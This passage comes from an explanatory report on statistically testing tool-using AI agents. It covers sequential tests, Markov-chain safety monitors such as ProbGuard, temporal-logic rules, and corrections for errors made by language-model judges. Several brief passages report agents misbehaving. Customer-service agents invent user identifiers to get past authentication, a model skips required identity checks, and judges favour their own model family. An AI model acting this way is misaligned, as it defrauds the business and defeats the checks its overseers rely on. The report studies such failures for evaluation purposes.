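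Model updates are harder to detect. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93 percent of support tickets correctly on Monday and, after an unannounced update, 71 percent on Wednesday. A sequential test with error limits of 5 percent would detect this drop after about a dozen runs on average, few enough to repeat the test daily. But if the pass rate fell only from 97 to 96.5 percent halfway through the shop's 5,000 conversations, a standard comparison of the two halves would miss the change more than four times in five. Keeping the model version fixed is therefore much safer than looking for changes afterwards. An update after the test also means that the result no longer describes the agent in use.

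### AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, runs an agent repeatedly and computes an interval for p, the probability that a run succeeds. It returns "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, if 90 percent of runs succeed and the threshold is 85 percent, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

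The main interval is the Wilson interval, whose coverage can fall below the claimed level. Suppose the shop requires p to be at least 0.999 and records 150 conversations. A single violation puts the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval at 0.9988, so the agent fails. But an agent with p = 0.999, which meets the requirement, has a 14 percent chance of at least one violation in 150 conversations. The chance of wrongly failing it is almost three times the intended 5 percent. With a Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bhardwaj uses for the formal proof, one violation would give an inconclusive verdict.

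The procedure for deciding whether to release a new version uses a sequential test to decide when to stop the runs, then applies a second test designed for a fixed number of runs. The second test's error limit does not account for the early stopping.

The experiments comprised 7,605 trials on five models and cost $227. The tasks came from online shopping, customer support and programming. In the comparison of run counts, which covered four of the models, the sequential test needed 22 runs where the fixed plan used 100.

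The sequential test always stopped at 22 runs because every run passed. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, it takes 22 straight passes to accept a pass rate of 100 percent over one of 90 percent. Agents that sometimes fail need more runs. To distinguish a pass rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent with the same error limits, Wald's approximate formula gives about 54 runs on average at either rate. A fixed sample would need about 100, so the saving is closer to half. Bhardwaj's example gives 34 runs when the true rate is 80 percent, but this does not follow from the formula in the paper.

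Two larger claims have much weaker support. The first concerns "behavioural fingerprints", which summarize each run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then checks whether the averages differ between two sets of runs. The paper's results table lists a detection rate of 86 percent for this method and zero for ordinary pass-or-fail testing. But the pass rate never fell in these experiments, and Bhardwaj had not yet tested the method on agents deliberately made worse. Without a known change to detect, nobody can tell correct alarms from false ones. An agent might also set off the alarm by writing longer answers while following every rule.

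The other claim is a saving of 100 percent from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. Stored runs are useful for checking an additional requirement on the same agent, but they can't show how a new version behaves. Bhardwaj accepts that testing a new version for a decline requires running it. A further claim, that the methods together cut costs by a factor of 5 to 20, comes from multiplying the typical savings expected from each.

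### The price of a trial

The trials in AgentAssay were cheap partly because they were short. In the first phase, the average run used between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, and cost at most a third of a cent. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, without giving a source. The difference determines which statistical plans the shop can afford:

| Plan | Runs | Cost at $0.003 a run | Cost at $10 a run |
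|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test of a 95 percent threshold, δ = 0.02, no failures | 70 | $0.21 | $700 |
| A clean record that rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $9 | $29,950 |
| An estimate of p to within 0.01 | 9,701 | $29 | $97,010 |

All three plans use error limits of 5 percent. The shop has little reason to settle for a small sample at the lower price, but at the higher price it may be able to afford only a threshold test, which it would have to repeat after each change to the agent.

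### One language model among 320 residents

Time can limit sampling as much as money. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* compares two versions of a residential segregation simulation. About 320 residents from two groups live on a grid. Each is happy if at least 70 percent of its neighbours belong to its own group, and unhappy residents move to an empty cell. In one version, a language model uses short statements such as "Sky is beautiful" to count one resident's similar neighbours. Ordinary code does all the other counting.

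The set-up avoids several of the problems with independence. For each run, MultiVeStA, the statistical model checker, supplies a new random seed, and the program builds a fresh simulation. The language model runs on a local machine, so no outside supplier can update it during the test.

MultiVeStA estimated the share of happy residents at each of 60 steps, with 95 percent intervals at most 0.1 wide. It stopped after 20 simulations of each version. Those 20 took about 2 seconds for the ordinary version and 8,917 seconds for the version with the language model, or over seven minutes per simulation. At that speed, 9,701 simulations run one after another would take 50 days.

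In both versions, the share of happy residents rose from about 0.65 to about 1, and statistical tests found no significant difference at any step. The paper concludes that the language model does not change the dynamics. But a non-significant result can also mean the sample was too small to reveal a difference. To show that two versions are nearly the same, a tester has to choose the largest tolerated difference in advance, such as 0.02, and obtain an interval for the difference that lies entirely between -0.02 and 0.02.

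The average over all residents is also poorly suited to detecting the language model's mistakes. One resident makes up 0.3 percent of the population, so even if the model misjudged that resident's happiness at every step, the average would change by only about 0.003, unless the resident's moves also affected many others. The permitted width of the interval was over thirty times as large.

In preliminary checks, the researchers gave four versions of Qwen3.5, an openly available language model, statements from imaginary neighbours and checked which tools each version called. The two smallest versions sometimes chose the wrong tool or never finished. The two larger ones were correct in all 24 checks, and the researchers used one of them in the simulation.

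Those 24 checks were eight prompts, each run three times at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt adds little information. Even if the eight prompts had been drawn at random from the simulation, eight successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. The hardest prompt described three neighbours, while a resident in the simulation can have eight.

The simulations could have provided a better test. The language model made 61 calls in each of the 20 runs, or 1,220 in total, and the program has data on every neighbour's true group. Comparing the model's answer in each call with the correct count would measure its error rate directly, although errors within a run may not be independent.

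### Fitting a Markov chain to recorded runs

A tester can also use recorded runs to build a small Markov chain and then calculate probabilities from it. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a limited set of states, and assign each moment of each run to one of them.
2. Count how often the agent moved from each state to each other state.
3. Divide each count by the total number of moves out of that state to estimate the transition probabilities.
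4. Give the chain to an exact model checker, or solve its equations directly.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a chain to predict trouble while an agent is working. An expert writes yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, so three statements give at most eight. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17 percent.

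The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. If this falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested it on a household agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to predicted danger | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
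| Warn the agent, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness, whereas stopping it made it safe largely by preventing it from finishing its tasks. A warning also changes how the agent behaves, so the calculated probabilities apply only to an agent that hasn't been warned.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard caused no false alarms in the safe scenarios and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning time to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then raised an alarm in every safe scenario too, so its alarms no longer distinguished safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

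ProbGuard guarantees mathematically that, with enough runs, the calculated probability is within a chosen distance of the true one at a chosen confidence, but these experiments did not meet the guarantee's conditions. For a distance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the household chains needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Some chains need so many because small errors in their transition probabilities can cause large errors in the final result. A weaker guarantee, covering only the safety property that ProbGuard checks, needed 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task or scenario because, they say, they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with limited data. Even with enough runs, neither guarantee would cover errors caused by a poor choice of states.

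*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps updating its model of the agent while the agent works. Developers define the states by hand, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug" for an agent that repairs software. Each tool use adds a transition to a Markov decision process, and the model checker Storm periodically recalculates the results. The framework is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its accuracy.

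One of AgentGuard's calculations gives the maximum probability of success, which is the probability under the best possible choice of actions in the model. The agent may choose worse actions, as the delivery robot did by always taking the bridge, so its actual probability of success may be lower.

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, finds the states automatically. It describes each step of a run by features such as the type of tool, an error code or a numerical summary of the text, then clusters similar steps so that each cluster becomes a state. Every completed run ends in success or failure. It also provides intervals for the transition probabilities and tests whether the chain fits the data.

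One test compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. The other checks whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one, which a Markov chain rules out. In all 15 artificial data sets that had this longer memory, the memory test detected the problem and the run-length test missed it.

In the main experiment, the researchers used Markov chains with some added noise to generate artificial runs imitating seven agent frameworks. For each framework, they fitted chains to 200 runs and compared them with 200 new ones. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a suitable chain when one exists, but not whether real agents behave like Markov chains.

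### When two situations share a state

Merging different situations into one state can give a badly wrong failure probability. Suppose the shop records 1,000 conversations with each of two refund agents and uses the agent's latest action as the state:

| Agent | 500 conversations | Other 500 conversations | True share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | check identity, look up order, refund | look up order, close | 0 |
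| Careless | check identity, look up order, close | look up order, refund | 0.5 |

Both agents produce the same counts, so the fitted chain is the same for both. Half of the conversations start with an identity check and half with an order lookup, and a lookup always follows the check. After a lookup, the agent issues a refund half the time and closes the case the other half.

In this chain, the probability of skipping the check is 0.5, and so is the probability of a refund after the lookup. The chain treats these events as independent, so it gives a violation probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both agents. This is too high for the careful agent and too low for the careless one. Sampling more conversations would not correct these errors, because the counts are already exact.

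Splitting the lookup into two states, one for verified customers and one for unverified customers, fixes this. The calculation then correctly gives 0 and 0.5. TraceToChain's memory test would detect the problem here, because the action before the lookup predicts what happens next. But if the agent always sent a message between the lookup and its final action, the test would not go back far enough to include the check.

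ProbGuard builds its states from the facts named in the requirement, so it would distinguish verified customers from unverified ones, but other facts can also affect the risk. Suppose 90 percent of the unverified customers are honest, and the agent eventually gives 1 percent of them an unauthorized refund. The other 10 percent are persistent impostors, who succeed 40 percent of the time. A single "unverified" state has a failure probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 4.9 percent. A monitor that intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.9 would calculate 95.1 percent and not intervene, even during a conversation with an impostor.

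Adding more facts makes such mergers less likely, but it also brings back the state explosion. Most of the states would never appear in a sample of practical size. The tester needs a set of states small enough to estimate and detailed enough to predict what the agent will do.

Rare failures are also hard to estimate. Many methods, including TraceToChain, add one to every count so that an event missing from the sample does not get a probability of zero. With five states and two possible endings, a state that occurred 200 times without a failure gets a failure probability of 1/207, or about 0.5 percent. If the true probability is one in a million, the estimate comes almost entirely from the added count.

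### Choosing between sampling and a fitted chain

Direct sampling does not require the shop to choose any states. The agent can use the whole conversation, however complicated, and the error bound still holds if the runs are independent and the judge is correct. Each estimate applies only to the property that the judge checked.

The shop can use the same recorded runs to check more requirements if it divides the permitted probability of error among them. By Okamoto's formula, estimating ten requirements to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence in all ten together, takes 29,958 runs, compared with 18,445 for one. If the shop only wants to know how often completed runs end in failure, a fitted chain adds nothing, because a chain with failure as one of its endings, fitted without added counts, gives exactly the share of failures in the recorded runs.

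The shop could use the chain to estimate things the recorded runs can't show directly, such as how many more cases the agent would resolve with 60 steps instead of 40, how a second identity-check tool would affect the result, or how likely the present conversation is to go wrong. These estimates depend on the agent behaving in each state as it did before. It may behave differently after 40 steps, when the conversation is longer than any in the sample, or after a new tool changes how it plans.

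An approximate answer may be enough for planning. The shop could use a fitted chain to compare several changes, make the most promising one, and then sample new conversations with the changed agent before deploying it.

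## Writing agents' requirements and judging their runs

Statistical model checking also assumes that a judge can decide whether each run met the requirement. Judging runs was easy for the Racetrack car, but an agent's requirements range from rules that a short program can check to standards that people disagree about.

### What a formula can capture

| Type of requirement | Example for the shop | What the formula leaves out |
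|---|---|---|
| Order of tool calls | No refund before a successful identity check | Whether the check would stop an impostor |
| Spending limit | Refunds in one conversation never exceed £200 in total | Ten refunds of £190 to one customer in ten conversations |
| Data access | The agent opens only the verified customer's orders | What it does with the data afterwards |
| Final database state | The right order is refunded once and no other record has changed | How the agent got there and what it told the customer |
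| Honesty | The agent announces a refund only if the log contains one | False or misleading statements about anything else |
| Helpfulness | The agent closes the case correctly within 40 steps | Whether the customer understood the answer |
| Avoiding harm | The agent never gives out another customer's address | Confirming to a violent former partner that a customer has moved |

A program can check the first four examples against the log and the database, and it can use the data recorded there. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language whose formulas can refer to a tool's output and current state, so a rule could compare a refund with the price of the order.

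The last three examples depend on the meaning of text. An agent could announce a refund by writing "that's all sorted, you'll have the money on Friday", so something has to interpret the message before a formula can use the atomic statement "the agent announces a refund". The examples also cover only a small part of honesty, helpfulness and harm. Benchmarks mix these types too. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, combines checks on the database and on required actions with assertions written in natural language.

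Researchers mostly formalise the first kind. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agents' behaviour. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them. The rules in these studies cover, for example, the order of actions, human approval, missing prerequisites in a robot's plan and collisions between robots. Another nine studies relied on language-model judges, training or mixed methods without a single formal basis. One of these was Constitutional AI, which trains a model on 58 principles written in plain language. These principles have no formal meaning, so a program cannot prove or disprove that the model complies with them. The survey's counts are approximate, because a repeat of the search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed.

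Even a rule about the order of events depends on what the log entries mean. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers to get past authentication. The shop should therefore set *verified* from the identity system's own records, not from the agent's report that it has checked.

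### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a temporal-logic language for rules about agents that use tools. A run is a list of tool calls, each with the tool's name, arguments, result and position. Formulas can use the usual temporal operators and refer to every item of some kind in the run, as in "every file the agent opened must eventually be closed". Users can also add their own yes-or-no functions.

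The shop could write its refund rule as

¬Called(refund) ∨ Before(identity_check, refund)

Without the first part, a conversation about a late parcel would fail, because Before is false if either call is missing. The rule is still too weak, because Before only compares the positions of the first two such calls. A run passes if the customer fails the identity check and the agent issues the refund anyway. The shop would also have to require the identity check to succeed, which the language allows.

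AgentLTL gives each run a compliance score between 0 and 1. The user assigns a weight to each rule, and the score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

An average score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the shop has ten equally weighted rules. An agent that always skips the identity check but follows the other nine rules scores 0.9, the same as an agent that follows all ten in 90 percent of conversations and breaks them all in the rest. AgentLTL also reports a verdict for each rule, and the shop should use those verdicts in its statistical tests.

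Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model. The tools did simple arithmetic under meaningless names such as "tool_a", so a model could not rely on what it already knew about them. A program worked through each task correctly and generated the rules from that run. Three of the models show how far compliance and correct answers can diverge:

| Model | Average compliance | Correct answers |
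|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% |

Every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls, satisfying between 11 and 69 percent of them. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the rules came from one correct run and a different order might have worked equally well.

The same rules can also control or train an agent. When the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, compliance rose for five of the seven models. Training a small model with the score as part of its reward raised its share of correct answers on unfamiliar procedures from 7.7 to 46.2 percent and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803.

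### The same answer with and without retrieval

To show why it matters how an agent reaches an answer, Elkoussy and Perez compare two runs in which an agent answers the same question about a program's code. In one, the agent searches the code and reads a file before answering. In the other, it gives the same answer without looking anything up, so a test that checks only the answer passes both runs.

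AgentLTL applies three rules. The agent must search before answering, it must read a file, and every name, file path or number in its answer must appear in a tool's output. The first run satisfies all three rules, and the second breaks them all. The second agent relies on what it learned in training, so its answer would be wrong if a programmer had since moved the function.

The researchers then tested the third rule on 160 questions about 16 collections of Python code. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. Across all three models, 52 percent of answers were correct for popular collections and 24 percent for obscure ones. This difference is consistent with the models answering from memory, although the collections also differed in size and complexity.

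A stricter prompt told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. More answers then satisfied the rule, but for the larger models most of the increase came from refusals. A refusal that names nothing satisfies the rule vacuously, as does the agent that always replies "please hold".

The rule may also misjudge answers that do name something. Elkoussy and Perez compared it with a language-model judge that saw the whole run. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of runs, but because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge 6.4 percent. They conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. If so, every answer the judge accepted would also satisfy the rule, and the two would have agreed on 85.5 percent of runs. The reported figures instead imply that about six in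 ten of the answers the judge accepted broke the rule. At least one of the methods must often be wrong, and only a human check could show which.

### Extracting rules from an agent's instructions

The shop has probably written many of its rules into the agent's instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from such instructions. Language-model judges then check each run against them. For one airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps.

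The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received full marks for their outcome, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Many violations were minor, and the most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check seven times.

People who checked samples of AgentPex's output found that nine of ten extracted rules fully matched the instructions, and the tenth lacked a condition. Nine of ten passages from the instructions had a corresponding rule. All 13 reported violations they checked were real. These results are encouraging, but with samples this small, as few as 56 percent of the rules could be right and as many as 25 percent of the reported violations could be false (95 percent Clopper-Pearson intervals). They checked only two runs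 that the judge had passed, so the results give almost no information about missed violations.

A missing condition can change a rule's meaning. If the instructions allow refunds without a supervisor's approval "for orders under £50" and the extracted rule omits those words, the judge will pass an unapproved refund of £500.

Extracted rules also need to use the same names as the log. *VIGIL* (2026) handles this by translating the specification separately for each run, using the actions and values that appear in that run. In a statistical test, two runs may then be checked against slightly different translations, so translation errors become part of the judge's error rate.

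### Translating plain language into temporal logic

A faulty translation of a rule is either an invalid formula, which a program detects immediately, or a valid formula with the wrong meaning. The shop's first attempt at its refund rule, ¬refund U≤40 verified, was valid but had the wrong meaning.

Language models often translate requirements into formulas that are valid but have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small open model. Without help, 51.4 percent of its translations were valid and 31.4 percent were correct. Enforcing the grammar of temporal logic and supplying relevant examples raised these figures to 92.8 and 67.1 percent, but more than a quarter of the valid formulas were still wrong.

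Dantas and colleagues report a larger gap for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid descriptions 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent were correct. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent correct. A PDDL description covers a whole task, so these figures do not apply directly to a single temporal rule. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo date from 2024, and current models may do much better.

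Each symbol in a formula must also be linked to the right facts, so the shop has to specify which log entry makes *verified* true. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply when translations had to include this step. Its benchmark provides example runs that should pass or fail each formula, and the shop can test its own rules the same way. Run A and the conversation about a late parcel should pass, and Run B should fail. This test catches the faulty "until" formula, which fails the late-parcel conversation.

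Examples can expose a wrong formula, but a wrong formula can also pass all of them. A version of the refund rule with a limit of 4 steps instead of 40 would give the right verdict on all three conversations. If a correct formula already exists, as in the test set for *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a program can check whether the translation is logically equivalent to it. The shop has no correct formula to compare against, so someone who understands both the rule and the logic has to read the translation.

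### Errors in the specification itself

Specifications written by experts also contain mistakes. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes 50 customer-service tasks for an airline. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page from Princeton's evaluation group HAL, lists grading or specification problems in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If these problems caused good runs to fail in all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would score 52 percent. The group now also reports separate results for the other 26 tasks.

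τ-bench judges a run by comparing the final database with a target. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this as an unambiguous test of success, but an unambiguous test can still have the wrong target. A program that uses a wrong answer key repeats the same error on every run, so a larger sample does not help.

Some faults cause successful runs to be marked as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. In 23 of them (15.3 percent), either the agent had succeeded (16 runs) or the task was broken (seven runs). *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes corrections to a benchmark that tests agents on building data pipelines. After the corrections, the measured success rate rose from 22.66 to 32.51 percent.

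Other faults let bad runs pass. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 programming tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. *Veritas* (2026) found 23 tasks in τ²-bench that gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The shop can catch many such faults before sampling by testing its checker on one run that does nothing and one known to be correct.

### How judge errors limit a test

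If a requirement depends on the meaning of text, the judge will usually be a person or a language model, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it fails good runs at a rate of at most e₁ and passes bad runs at a rate of at most e₂. Younes and Simmons analysed this situation in 2002 as part of their work on nested probabilities. If the true pass rate is p, the pass rate that the judge reports lies, on average, between

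p(1 − e₁) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e₂)

The lower limit applies if the judge rejects every bad run and as many good ones as allowed. The upper limit applies if it passes every good run and as many bad ones as allowed.

Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an agent with p = 0.99 from one with p = 0.97, and both error rates are at most 2 percent:

| True pass rate | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
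|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 | 1 − 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9902 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9506 | 1 − 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.9706 |

The ranges overlap between 0.9702 and 0.9706. A long-run reported rate of 0.9704 could come from either agent, so no number of runs is guaranteed to separate them. If the judge were strict with the better agent and lenient with the worse one, the worse agent could appear slightly better.

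If both error rates have the same limit e, the ranges separate only when e is below 0.02/1.02, or about 1.96 percent. The judge's error limit must therefore be slightly smaller than the difference the shop wants to detect.

Younes shows in *Acceptance Sampling and its Use in Probabilistic Verification* that when the ranges do not overlap, an ordinary test still works with a narrower indifference region. With both errors limited to 1 percent, the region narrows from 0.97–0.99 to 0.9703–0.9801. By Wald's approximate formula, with α and β at 5 percent, this raises the average number of runs for the better agent from about 290 to about 1,400.

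The judge's error rate on good runs matters more than its error rate on bad ones, because nearly all the runs here are good. With e₁ at 0.5 percent and e₂ at 20 percent, the better agent's reported rate is at least 0.985 and the worse agent's is at most 0.976. The shop can therefore tell the two agents apart even though the judge may miss a fifth of violations.

### Correcting the judge's errors

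The ranges overlap because the shop knows only upper limits on the error rates. If e₁ and e₂ are the actual rates, the reported pass rate q is p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₂, which gives

p = (q − e₂) / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. If the judge fails 2 percent of good runs, passes 10 percent of bad ones and gives an overall pass rate of 0.95, then the corrected pass rate p is 0.85/0.88, or about 0.966.

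In practice, people have to estimate the judge's error rates by checking a random subsample, and this can cancel the benefit of using the judge. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 runs and people check 500. Only about 17 of the 500 will be bad, and small errors in the estimate of e₁ have a large effect on the corrected estimate, which has a standard error of about 0.79 percentage points. Using only the 500 human verdicts would give a standard error of 0.81 points.

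A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same data. It starts with the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the subsample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate in the subsample)

The factor λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the human pass rate is 0.96, the judge's two rates are 0.95 and 0.94, and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.966. In the shop's example, the standard error falls to about 0.57 points, as if people had checked roughly 1,000 runs. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate depends increasingly on the human verdicts (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

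When the decision is whether an agent's failure rate is below a threshold, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the cut-off instead. Suppose the shop requires a failure rate below 5 percent, and in the subsample the judge catches 90 percent of bad runs and wrongly fails 2 percent of good ones. The judge would then be expected to fail 6.4 percent of runs from an agent exactly at the limit. With 500 human-checked runs and 10,000 judged ones, the paper's formula lowers the cut-off from 6.4 percent to about 5.2 percent to allow for uncertainty. An agent needs a true failure rate of about 3.7 percent to have an even chance of passing.

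Feng and colleagues found that tests with estimated error rates were clearly less powerful than a test with known error rates. They present their error control as valid for finite samples, but the cut-off relies on a normal approximation. If the judge happens to catch every bad run in a small subsample, the formula treats the judge's detection rate as certain. The normal interval has the same fault when every run passes.

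### Errors that depend on the agent

All these corrections require judge error rates that apply to the agent under test. Rates measured on one version of the agent may not apply to the next, because the new version may make different mistakes, and these may be harder for the judge to detect.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three language models' verdicts on a coding agent's fixes with the results of running the software's tests. The fixes came from 35 configurations of the agent, each of which had tried to fix the same 250 software problems. The models accepted failed fixes more often when the fixes came from more capable agents, possibly because better agents write more convincing wrong answers.

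Li then compared 20 pairs of versions, mostly successive releases. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one increased the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because the correction divides any mismatch by 1 − e₁ − e₂. If that quantity is 0.25, a mismatch of 4 points becomes an error of 16. The software tests are also imperfect, and people have not yet reviewed the fixes independently.

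Li also compared two customer-service agents on τ-bench. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between them because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark did not score. The judge and the benchmark applied different requirements, so their disagreement alone does not show which was wrong.

Fiedler found a similar reversal on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true value. The judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so its verdicts held little information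 for a correction to use.

Judges may also favour models related to them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank each other's answers to medical questions. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four models judging complaint handling, a task close to the refund agent's, favoured their own model family. The shop should therefore choose a judge from outside the agent's model family, although such a judge can still have other biases.

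The safest remedy is to check a new random subsample for every version of the agent, but the judge then saves little work when the shop compares two versions. In Li's simulations with 80 correctly labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5 percent. Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ, and the judge's errors can easily obscure these.

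The shop can reduce this work by giving the judge fewer questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules that a program can check from those that require interpreting the text. A program can check the refund rule and the spending limit in all 10,000 conversations, so people only need to audit the judge's verdicts on questions such as whether the agent misled the customer.

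## From test environments to real use

Even with independent runs and a perfect judge, a test result applies to the shop's customers only if the test conversations resemble theirs. For most agent tests, designers write a fixed set of tasks instead of sampling from real use. Each task includes a request, the records behind it and the correct outcome, and they run the agent on every task one or more times.

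### Few tasks, many runs

Chance enters such a test in two ways. The designers could have written other tasks, and the agent could have done better or worse on the same ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, calculate the effect of each. Suppose the shop draws m tasks at random and runs the agent r times on each. Let B be the variance of the agent's true pass rates across tasks, and let W be the average of q(1 − q), where q is the pass rate on one task. The variance of the overall score is

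B/m + W/(m × r)

Extra runs per task shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of the error:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.068 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.065 |
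| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.065 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.025 |

Sixty tasks run once each are as informative as 20 tasks run forever.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated the case in the second row and got an average score of 0.4825. When they accounted for the tasks, the standard error was 0.073 and the approximate 95 percent interval was 0.34 to 0.63. Wrongly treating all 400 runs as independent reduced the standard error to 0.025 and narrowed the interval to 0.43 to 0.53.

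If every customer brought one of those 20 tasks, the shop could ignore B and make its estimate as precise as it liked by adding runs. To learn about other requests, it should ideally draw a new task for every run. The formulas for independent runs then apply unchanged. Repeating tasks makes sense mainly when a task takes much more work to write than to run, or when the shop wants to know how consistent the agent is.

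### Clustered errors

Tasks that resemble each other cause the same problem as repeated runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that evaluators of language models use clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. If s_i is the score on question i, s̄ the average score and n the number of questions, then

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

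The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, such as two questions about the same passage. When the answers to such questions tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the variance grows.

The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into several languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

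Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a temperature of 0 removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, which cancels the gain. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends analysing the difference on each question. This halves the variance of the comparison if the models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

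Some later benchmarks similarly report their uncertainty. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests agents on the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers, gives Gemini 3 Flash a score of 24.0 percent, with an interval from 20.7 to 27.3. It reports no statistically significant difference between this model and GPT-5.2, the other leader. *evalci* (2026) provides ready-made software for clustered errors and paired comparisons, and notes that all its methods are decades old.

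### Success in every attempt

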